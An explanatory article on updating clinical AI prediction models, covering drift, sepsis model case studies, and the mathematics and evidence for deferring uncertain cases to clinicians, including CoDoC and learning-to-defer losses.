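# Deferring to clinicians when an update to a clinical AI model may make it worse

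## Clinical prediction models, their updates and the option to defer

A clinical prediction model uses a hospital's data on a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or suffer an event. Hospitals use these models to catch infections early and to anticipate deaths or readmissions. Developers update the models as patients and medical practice change, but an update occasionally makes a model worse, for everyone or for one group of patients. One proposed safeguard is for the system to withhold its prediction and leave the decision to a clinician. This may be the cautious choice, but clinicians also make mistakes, and patients miss out when the system withholds a correct prediction that would have helped them.

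### From score to bedside

Sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, is a common target for such models because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a successor in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the successor through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Both versions give every patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, recalculated every 15 minutes. A score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. Hospitals mostly use models like these, which their record vendor built and whose output appears inside the record, according to Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023) in *MLHOps*, a review of how to run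 machine learning in health care.

An alert can help a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a different sepsis model, COMPOSER, used in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert went to the nurse because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and may not have the right chart open. The nurse then chose a response, which in over half of cases was to notify the physician immediately. In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died, compared with 11.4% projected from earlier data (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had no comparison group from the same months and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Any benefit probably came from faster treatment, since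 patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse reported that they would notify the physician.

### Four measures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it gives a risk of 80% will have the event.

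Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets its threshold, and a model with reasonable values for both can still raise many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second Epic model had a specificity of 83%. About 41 in every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of those 41, along with about 163 of the other 959, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct. To reach the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A score of 30 therefore means something different at each hospital, even though the product has the same name.

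A model's calibration can also worsen while its AUROC stays the same. If every predicted risk doubles, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, doesn't change, but the probabilities are all wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which the models kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted risks drifted from the actual risks. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed this drift.

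### Drift

The general name for this trouble is drift, a change over time in patients, practice or data that makes a model less accurate. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the view of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. They sort drift by which probability has moved. Write X for the inputs and y for the outcome:

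- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. In one breast-screening programme a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images slightly, and an AI system that nobody had touched began recalling three times as many women.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), how common the outcome is or how hospitals label it. COVID-19 did this to pneumonia rates.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the outcome to expect for given inputs. New diagnostic criteria can produce it overnight, since the same blood result now counts as disease.

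Rotalinti and colleagues point out that any of these changes can produce the same fall in accuracy, so we cannot tell from the fall alone which one has happened. The right repair depends on the cause. Moving a threshold may be enough when the scanner has changed, but it will do little if the disease now has a different definition.

### Kinds of update

A model update is any change to a deployed model, and updates differ enormously in how much they disturb. The ladder is easiest to see in a logistic regression, the classic form of risk score, which computes a patient's risk p from inputs x₁ to xₖ as

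log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) describes updates from smallest to largest. The smallest changes only the intercept a to match a new rate of disease, and the next also multiplies all the b's by one common factor. Both are forms of recalibration. Revision re-estimates individual b's for risk factors whose effect has changed, and a larger revision adds new inputs. The largest update discards the old coefficients and refits the whole model on new data. For neural networks, Khattak and colleagues add fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, and editing, which alters its behaviour on known errors.

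The two lowest steps add a constant to every patient's log-odds or multiply them all by the same positive number. This cannot change how patients rank, so AUROC stays the same, but it can move patients across a fixed alert threshold. From revision upwards, the ranking itself can change, and evidence about the old model becomes less and less informative about the new one. More extensive updates also need more data. Otokiti and colleagues report that the general advice for small samples is to make no update at all.

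When Epic moved its sepsis model from version 1 to version 2, it replaced the algorithm, the training data and the definition of a correct answer. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, and the second as a large set of small decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data, with the Sepsis-3 consensus definition as the target.

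### The cost of standing still

For these reasons, a hospital might prefer to leave a working model alone, and many do. Khattak and colleagues observe that developers have generally locked clinical models after the US Food and Drug Administration approved them, or have updated them once, ad hoc.

The Epic case shows that locking a model can keep a worse version in use. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients and found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, though some of its lead presumably comes from local training, which version 1 never had. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside evaluations of version 1 found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. More than 100 health care organisations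 were still using version 1 in August 2025.

A model's performance can decay slowly enough to be easy to ignore. In a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharges, summarised in a review by Guan and colleagues, models of in-hospital death stayed useful for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse. The review also describes a risk of updating, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new patients loses what it had learned from earlier ones, including about rare conditions. Neither updating nor leaving a model unchanged is a safe default, so a third option, giving no prediction, looks attractive.

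### Abstention, deferral and override

Abstention means the system gives no prediction, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Deferral is abstention in which a named human expert then decides the case. Both are the system's choice, whereas in an override the clinician sees the prediction and decides against it.

To reduce false alarms, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) designed COMPOSER to abstain on unfamiliar patients. As *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes, it compares each patient with the patients in its training data and marks unfamiliar ones "indeterminate", for instance when values are missing or wrong. This is not deferral, because the mark does not send the patient to any particular doctor. A second opinion can also come from a language model, as in the later system described in *Development and prospective implementation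 of a large language model based system*. When a COMPOSER score falls in an uncertain middle range, the language model assesses whether the patient has sepsis or a condition resembling it. Nurses in San Diego also overrode alerts when they read them and answered that no infection was suspected.

Epic's version 2 comes with a cruder form of abstention. Its developer advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores varied too much. The advice seems sensible, but between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis during that period, and Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of their analysis. Clinicians were presumably looking after those patients, but a blank score gives them no particular reason to examine a patient more closely.

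Deferral in the full sense has its own research literature. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, the deferral rule that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer each case. Older work on abstention applied a fixed penalty to every case without a prediction. Mozannar and Sontag instead penalize the expert's actual mistakes, so the rule hands a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They treat override as the reverse problem, in which the expert accepts or rejects the classifier's decision. In practice, a clinician who overrides the model has already seen its answer and may have been swayed by it, unlike one who receives a deferred case.

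### One hard patient, or one unproven version

"The system should defer" can mean that a patient is hard for the model, so a clinician should decide that case while the model continues to make predictions for others. Software makes this case-level decision instantly from the patient's data. The phrase can also mean that a new version of the model is unproven, so nobody should see its predictions yet, even for easy cases. A hospital, manufacturer or regulator makes this version-level decision from validation studies, perhaps over months.

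A method for deciding when a model should defer on a patient may not detect that an update has made the model worse. COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar patients would still pass an ordinary patient to a new version that had learned something false about ordinary patients. A learned deferral rule has a similar weakness. Mozannar and Sontag fit theirs to past cases, outcomes and expert decisions, assuming that all of these come from one fixed distribution, but developers often update a model because the distribution has changed. If the new version is confident but wrong, a rule that relies on its confidence will not defer to the clinician.

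Call the deployed model version 1 and the proposed update version 2. A hospital that distrusts version 2 can keep version 1 running without sending any extra cases to clinicians. It needs to defer to clinicians only if it also distrusts version 1, or if it uses version 2 for some patients and withholds the model's output for the rest. Meanwhile, version 2 can run silently, computing scores that no clinician sees, so the hospital can gather evidence on its performance without affecting care. The four health systems in the Epic study did the reverse. After switching to version 2, they kept version 1 scoring every patient in the background, which let the researchers compare the two.

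### The argument for deferring

Khattak and colleagues propose deferring when an update is in doubt, in a single hedged sentence. After noting that modifications can degrade a model and introduce bias, they conclude that "it may be preferable to avoid making a prediction and defer the decision" to an expert later in the process. They then discuss practical questions, such as which data to retrain on.

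The sentence cites two papers, one for each half. For the harm, the reference list gives Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, who show that a new model goes wrong when it learns from outcomes that the old model's predictions have already changed. Their remedies are to model the interventions explicitly, to keep back a group of patients who get no score, or to control the interventions directly. Deferral is not among them. For the remedy, the list gives Mozannar and Sontag, whose paper is not about updates at all and whose experts are mostly simulated. So neither paper supports the step from "this update may be harmful" to "let the clinician decide". The review takes that step itself, and it needs three premises:

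1. An update can do harm.
2. Someone, or the system itself, can recognise the harm in time to withhold the prediction.
3. The clinician does better than the model on the cases handed over.

The following sections examine each premise in turn. The first is the easiest to accept. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because outcomes arrive late and an unproven update is not necessarily harmful. The third concerns only the cases passed from the model to clinicians, which clinicians may also find difficult, so their average accuracy is not enough to establish it. If the third premise is false but the other two are true, the hospital still has a good reason to stop version 2, but returning to version 1 may be better than deferring to clinicians.

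## When a model should hand a case to a clinician

Deferring helps a patient only if the clinician is more likely than the model to be right about that patient, and by enough to justify the clinician's time. Chow published the oldest rule for abstention in 1970, and later methods still start from it, but it does not take the clinician into account.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and giving no prediction costs c, the abstention cost. Let p be the probability that the model's top diagnosis is correct, given the patient's data. If the model predicts, the expected cost is

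p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

If it abstains, the cost is c. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when 1 − p > c, which rearranges to

abstain when p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.10, the model should answer only when p is at least 0.90. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the rule produces a middle band in which the model abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the model predicts disease above 80% and no disease below 20%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision in this example, so small calibration errors can change the decision only near a cut-off.

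The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) states that the penalty for abstaining must be higher than the penalty for a correct answer and lower than the penalty for a wrong one. For a yes-or-no question it must also be below 0.5, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model would never abstain if the penalty were higher.

Hospitals rarely consider a missed case and a false alarm equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a case of sepsis, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining, and let q be the probability of sepsis. The expected penalty is then 10q for dismissing the patient and 1 − q for raising the alarm, so the model should dismiss patients only when q is below 2% and raise the alarm only when q is above 80%. It should abstain for everyone in between, which could be a large share of a ward.

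All of this depends on the model's probabilities being right, including for uncommon diseases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites recent evidence that medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically, and other evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions when calibration differs between conditions, even if the average calibration error is small. A model that is overconfident about a rare disease will keep predicting in cases where Chow's rule, applied to the true probability, would have made it abstain.

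The other weakness is that c has to cover the clinician's time, the delay and the chance that the clinician gets the diagnosis wrong, and has the same value for every patient.

### Counting the clinician's mistakes

If we know who will decide the deferred case, we can put that person's errors into the calculation. Let e be the chance that the clinician is right on cases like this one, and d the cost of asking. Deferring costs (1 − e) + d, while predicting still costs 1 − p. So the rule becomes

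defer when e − d > p.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, which applies to any finished model and any measure of loss. The model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking the expert.

Suppose the model is 85% sure of a patient's diagnosis, the abstention cost is 0.10, the clinician is right on 80% of such cases, and the cost of asking is 0.02. Chow's rule abstains because 0.85 is below its cut-off of 0.90. The expert-aware rule predicts because 0.85 is above 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Over 1,000 such patients, the model would misdiagnose 150. The clinician would misdiagnose 200, and asking would add the equivalent of another 20 errors. Chow's rule hands these patients to the clinician because it treats doing so as equivalent to 100 errors, when the true figure is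 220.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. If the model is 92% sure and the clinician is right 97% of the time, the model predicts under Chow's rule because 0.92 is above 0.90. Under the expert-aware rule, it defers because 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, which is above 0.92.

The value of e should be the clinician's accuracy on cases like the one being decided, not their average accuracy. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of all X-rays but on only 80% of those that are hard for the model. A hospital that used 95% in the formula would defer the patient in the first example to the radiologist, even though that would give a worse expected result.

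The penalty for deferring, d, can also vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as changing with the state of the system when experts have limited capacity, as clinicians in a hospital do. Suppose the clinician is right 90% of the time and the model 85%, a difference of 0.05. The case should go to the clinician when d is 0.02, but the model should answer it if a long queue raises d to 0.08.

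*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this approach "learning to defer" and proved that the older approach, abstaining at a fixed cost, is the special case in which the human decision-maker has the same expected loss on every example. The fixed abstention cost then equals that loss plus the cost of asking. In the worked case, the abstention cost c is 0.10 and the cost of asking d is 0.02, so Chow's rule would be right for a clinician who errs on 8% of every kind of case, but the actual clinician errs on 20% of cases like this one.

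They illustrate this with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes those patients to a doctor, who can run further tests. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising unpigmented melanoma, it may be better for the model to predict despite its uncertainty. For diseases the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

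Madras and colleagues make the same point about fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. But the fairness of a combined system is hard to predict from the fairness of its parts. In a 2020 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive than other tweets. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for a classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when a rule based on confidence scores divided the tweets between the two.

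### Training the model and the rule together

Nobody knows p and e for a real patient, so a system has to estimate them or learn the decision some other way. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method needs the true answer y and the expert's answer m for every past case. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer to input x, and let r(x) be 1 when the system defers and 0 when it predicts. The team loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

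where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over patients. The loss counts the classifier's mistakes where the system predicts and the expert's mistakes where it defers, so minimising it maximises team accuracy. An extra charge for asking can go into the second term.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. A slight change to a network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the number of mistakes doesn't show how to adjust the parameters. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss used in place of the real one.

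Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating deferral as one more diagnosis. For K possible diagnoses, the network produces K + 1 scores, g₁ to g_K for the diagnoses and g_defer for handing the case over. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j).

The loss on one training case is then

−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer.

The first term raises the share of the true diagnosis. The second raises the share of deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. After training, the model chooses the option with the largest share.

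In the worked case, many patients have identical data, 85% of them have the disease, and an expert is right on 80% of them. The network should learn shares in the proportions 0.85 for disease, 0.15 for no disease and 0.80 for deferral, because these minimize the loss. Dividing by their sum, 1.80, gives 0.47, 0.08 and 0.44. Disease has the largest share, so the system predicts disease instead of deferring, which matches the expert-aware rule when consulting the expert carries no penalty.

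Mozannar and Sontag proved that this holds in general. Their surrogate is consistent, meaning that any model that minimises it also minimises the team loss. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, and they note that it may be of little use when the best predictor lies outside the chosen class of models.

The experiments used simulated experts, or experts whose answers were sampled from those of online workers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method's advantage was largest when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, it reached a team accuracy of 70.1%, against 62.3% for a system that trained one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert would be correct, then compared their confidence. With the online workers' answers, the method scored 96.3% against 95.1%, but it deferred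 48% of the images while the other system deferred 21%. The experiment did not penalize deferrals. If each had counted as 0.05 of an error, the extra deferrals would have more than cancelled the gain.

### What the surrogate gets wrong

A system can make the right decision and still report the wrong probabilities. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines how to estimate the expert's chance of being right from a trained network's outputs. At the ideal solution, this chance equals s_defer / (1 − s_defer), and in the worked case 0.444 / 0.556 does give 0.80. But nothing in training keeps s_defer below one half, and at 0.55 the formula gives 122%. In the paper's CIFAR-10 simulation, 39.4% of test images produced estimates above 100%.

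When they capped those values at 1, the estimates of the expert's accuracy were still off by 7.58 percentage points on average. Replacing the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each diagnosis and for the expert's correctness cut the error to 3.01 points without reducing accuracy. A later analysis, *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023), traces the problem to a loss function that treats deferral and the diagnoses symmetrically, and fixes it with an asymmetric softmax. A hospital needs a meaningful estimate of the expert's accuracy to adjust the rule for a busier night or to tell a doctor how reliable doctors have been on such cases.

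The other known fault is underfitting, where training leaves the classifier weaker than it could be. Narasimhan et al. (2022), in *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that existing losses encourage underfitting when deferring carries a high penalty. The reason can be seen in the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest one. If the expert is wrong and asking adds a penalty of d, deferring has the largest penalty, 1 + d. The true diagnosis has no penalty, so its weight is 1 + d, while each wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1 and a weight of d. With 100 diagnoses and d = 0.02, the wrong ones have a combined weight of 1.98, compared with 1.02 for the true one. With only two diagnoses, the wrong one has a weight of just 0.02, so a yes-or-no sepsis model should underfit much less.

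*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the same problem arises with several experts, even when there is no penalty for asking. Each expert adds an option to the softmax. If three clinicians are each right on 80% of the patients in the worked case, the share for disease falls from 0.47 to 0.25 and the share for no disease from 0.08 to 0.04, so the gap that the network has to detect shrinks by nearly half. When Liu, Cao and colleagues added simulated specialists in different dog breeds to an image classifier, overall accuracy fell, although each specialist brought new knowledge. Their remedy is to reward only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each training case.

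Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this remedy lowers the scores of all other experts who were also right, so a rare specialist can lose out to a slightly more popular colleague. Their network has one softmax for the diagnoses and an independent output for each expert, matching p and e in the rule, instead of treating deferral as an extra class. This method beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a dataset of clothing images. Both 2026 papers use general benchmarks, and neither includes a clinical test of these repairs.

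### Fitting a rule to a finished model

The argument for training the classifier and the deferral rule together is that the classifier can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and may fit neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, the expert can handle the larger group and the classifier can be fitted mainly to the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials, training the two together gained an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) over training them separately.

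However, that gain appeared only when they set a weight in the loss to zero, so that the classifier ignored every case the expert got right. With the weight at 1, the joint method only matched the separate one. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is not consistent at any weight other than 1, so the version that produced the gain lacked the consistency guarantee. In a hospital, a classifier specialised in this way is also a poor substitute when the expert is away, because it has never learned the expert's cases.

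Most hospitals can't train the model and the deferral rule together. They buy a finished model, and regulation or the vendor's property rights may forbid changing it. Soen and colleagues add that retraining today's large models can be too expensive. Hospitals can instead leave the model unchanged and fit only the deferral rule, which researchers call post-hoc or two-stage learning. Narasimhan et al. propose this approach to address underfitting. In their method, a second function learns to defer when the finished model's chance of error exceeds the cost of the expert. Such a rule is fitted to one model and one group of clinicians, so it may need refitting when either changes.

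The simplest post-hoc rule is a cut-off on the model's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies handing cases from one model to another and finds that a confidence cut-off is enough when the second model errs at a constant rate, which is also the condition in Madras and colleagues' theorem. A learned rule can do better if the second model is stronger on some inputs than on others. But if nothing in the data predicts the second model's mistakes, the learned rule reduces to the confidence cut-off. In a clinic, the doctor takes the place of the second model, so a learned rule needs a record of the doctor's past decisions and can improve on the cut-off only if the doctor's mistakes follow some pattern.

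Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, had no such record, so they improved the estimate of the model's own uncertainty. They trained 50 networks on the same diagnosis and measured how much the networks disagreed. Another network used the 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty to either give a diagnosis or defer. They scored the system by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the system deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 of 0.96 on the rest. The same method without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69%. Their score for all patients assumes that the experts diagnose every deferred patient correctly, so it can't show whether deferral helped.

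### CoDoC

The fullest clinical example of a post-hoc rule is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind built with several health organisations. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023. CoDoC is added to a diagnostic model that can't be altered. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test, and it never uses the image itself.

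CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the clinician and the model are right at each score. It combines the two estimates into an "advantage function", Dvijotham and colleagues' term for the gain from deferring at that score. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity, replacing Chow's equal weighting of errors. The system defers wherever the gain favours the clinician. It typically accepts the model's answer at very low and very high scores and defers in between. This is the expert-aware rule with the model's score as the only information about the patient.

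An earlier method searched for the pair of cut-offs that worked best on past cases. With few cases, many pairs do equally well, and the data can't show which will work on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates, so the advantage function crosses zero at definite points. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the large datasets, but CoDoC did better on mammograms from New York, where it had only 26 cancers to learn from.

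The table gives some of the main results as sensitivity / specificity in per cent. For the UK, "clinicians" means two readers with a third opinion when needed, which is the standard there.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, 25,856 women | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US community screening, 8,981 cases | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
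| New York mammograms, 7,074 exams, another developer's AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays in Dhaka, third of five AI systems | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

In the UK data, CoDoC found about as many cancers as the double readers and raised fewer false alarms. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a fall closer to a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer. The number of readings per case dropped from 2.1 to 0.7. A different setting raised sensitivity to 71.0%, at a specificity of 95.1%. In the New York data, the AI alone was far worse than the radiologists, yet combining the two improved on the radiologists' results. The sensitivity there was measured on only about 30 cancers, so a single missed tumour changes it by more than three percentage points.

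The US community data partly test how a model performs on new patients. The AI did noticeably worse there than in the UK, but CoDoC, refitted on local cases, outperformed both the AI and the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues report that even 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. In the UK, CoDoC had no access to age but still deferred more women over 70, a group in which the AI had lower specificity than the readers. CoDoC made up much of that shortfall but did not outperform the readers.

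The tuberculosis study shows that deferral does not always help. Its 23,954 participants had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test, and five commercial AI systems read the X-rays. All five did better than the radiologists. CoDoC still raised the specificity of three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not improve the best two. To find out whether more data would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule use up to ten separate deferral bands and trained it on the test cases themselves, which should make any method look better than it is. The best two systems still gained almost nothing, because their confidence scores contained no information about where a radiologist would do better. A hospital could run this check before adopting deferral, and again after an update, since clinicians might be unable to improve on a better version 2.

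*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), an abstract on Google's research site, also reports 11% fewer false positives and 93% less reading for clinicians in lung cancer screening. All of the CoDoC results come from old records, which is why *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical". The radiologists had read the images as part of their normal work, without knowing that a model would later select which ones needed a clinician. Clinicians may decide differently when they know this.

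### A test with real radiologists in 2026

Most published tests of learned deferral on medical images have simulated the human reader. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without help from an AI system. They kept the AI fixed and trained a deferral rule for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Unlike CoDoC's rule, theirs could use the image and the type of finding as well as the AI's output.

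Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist did not improve accuracy. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the best rule for choosing between them on 92.0%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rule overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. When they added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5% with 38% of cases deferred. Radiologists who always saw the AI's output were right on only 92.3% of findings, so the gain came from choosing when to show it.

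Two details limit what a hospital can conclude from this. The radiologists had read different subsets of the images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one composite reader, which may be more accurate than the radiologist on duty. On two larger datasets, where the two-way rule did beat both the AI and the readers, the researchers had to simulate the AI and its effect on the radiologists.

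The formal surrogate losses did worse here than a simpler method. A small network trained simply to predict whether each reader would be correct reached the 97.5%, while the best version with a consistent surrogate reached 94.4%. Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, so it means little with 324 images. The small network did just as well when its only input was the type of finding, with no image and no AI output. In this dataset, the whole gain could come from assigning each type of finding to the right reader, and information about the individual patient added nothing.

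## How an update that is better on average can be worse for some patients

The argument for deferring starts from the premise that an update can do harm. An update from version 1 to version 2 can make a model worse in four ways:

- Lower overall accuracy: version 2 is right less often across all patients.
- Lower accuracy in a subgroup: version 2 is right less often for, say, women or older patients, whatever happens to the average.
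- New errors: version 2 is wrong about patients whom version 1 got right.
- Changed ranking: version 2 puts patients in a different order of risk, so a sick patient can fall down the list.

A hospital that compares only overall accuracy can miss the last three. Suppose both versions give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
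| Version 1 right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Version 1 wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Version 2 corrects 11 of version 1's 20 errors but makes six new ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85% and 17 patients have a prediction flip. Suppose that version 1 was right about 16 of the 20 oldest patients, and that all six new errors but only one correction fall in this group. Accuracy for the oldest patients then drops from 80% to 55%, while for everyone else it rises from 80% to 92.5%.

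*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI system for breast screening, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928 with the update. Among the 737 cancers that screening had found, 58 moved up into the highest of ten risk scores and 11 dropped out of it. Among the 200 interval cancers, which are diagnosed in the two years or so after a screening that missed them, 23 moved up and 24 dropped out, so the update brought no net gain on the cancers that radiologists most need help with. Deferring those 24 cases to radiologists would have been a poor remedy, because both radiologists had originally read 20 of them as normal.

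### Harm to a subgroup

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict readmission, death and pneumonia after surgery. They then followed the models through 1.57 million further operations, up to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted from the observed ones, which happened two to six times per model.

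Recalibration mostly helped, but its effect on the gaps between groups was unpredictable. The original pneumonia model lost accuracy over the decade, more for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy but reduced its sensitivity to below the level at launch. Readmissions had become rarer, so the original model was probably overestimating risk and flagging too many patients. Lowering the predicted risks would have removed false alarms, but also the flags for some patients who did return to hospital.

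The data used for retraining also matter. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps between groups of young people with diabetes widened when the model was retrained only on the latest patients.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone is worse off. In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed over time because the predictions for men got worse. Updating the model corrected the predictions for men, so the gap stayed wider than it would have without the update. For this reason, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) recommends reporting each group's error rates alongside the gap.

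They also show that an audit can easily misjudge a change in the gap. Suppose version 1 has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, and version 2 has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 percentage points. With 2,000 patients in the first group and 500 in the second, an audit would on average report growth of only about 3 points. Chance differences between the samples make version 1 appear to have a gap of about 2 points when it has none, and the audit subtracts this from version 2's gap.

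More data within each group would help, but even large audits can be inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, with 1,250 observations in each of ten periods, to test whether the gap had changed by more than half a percentage point. A standard statistical method reached a conclusion in only 81 audits, and three of those conclusions were wrong. Another method reached 419 conclusions on the same data, but 43 were wrong, including 13 that reported a reduction in the gap when there was none.

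### New errors and backward compatibility

A new error can do more damage than an old one because clinicians may have learned where the old model fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model that is 95% accurate at predicting readmission. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model on those patients.

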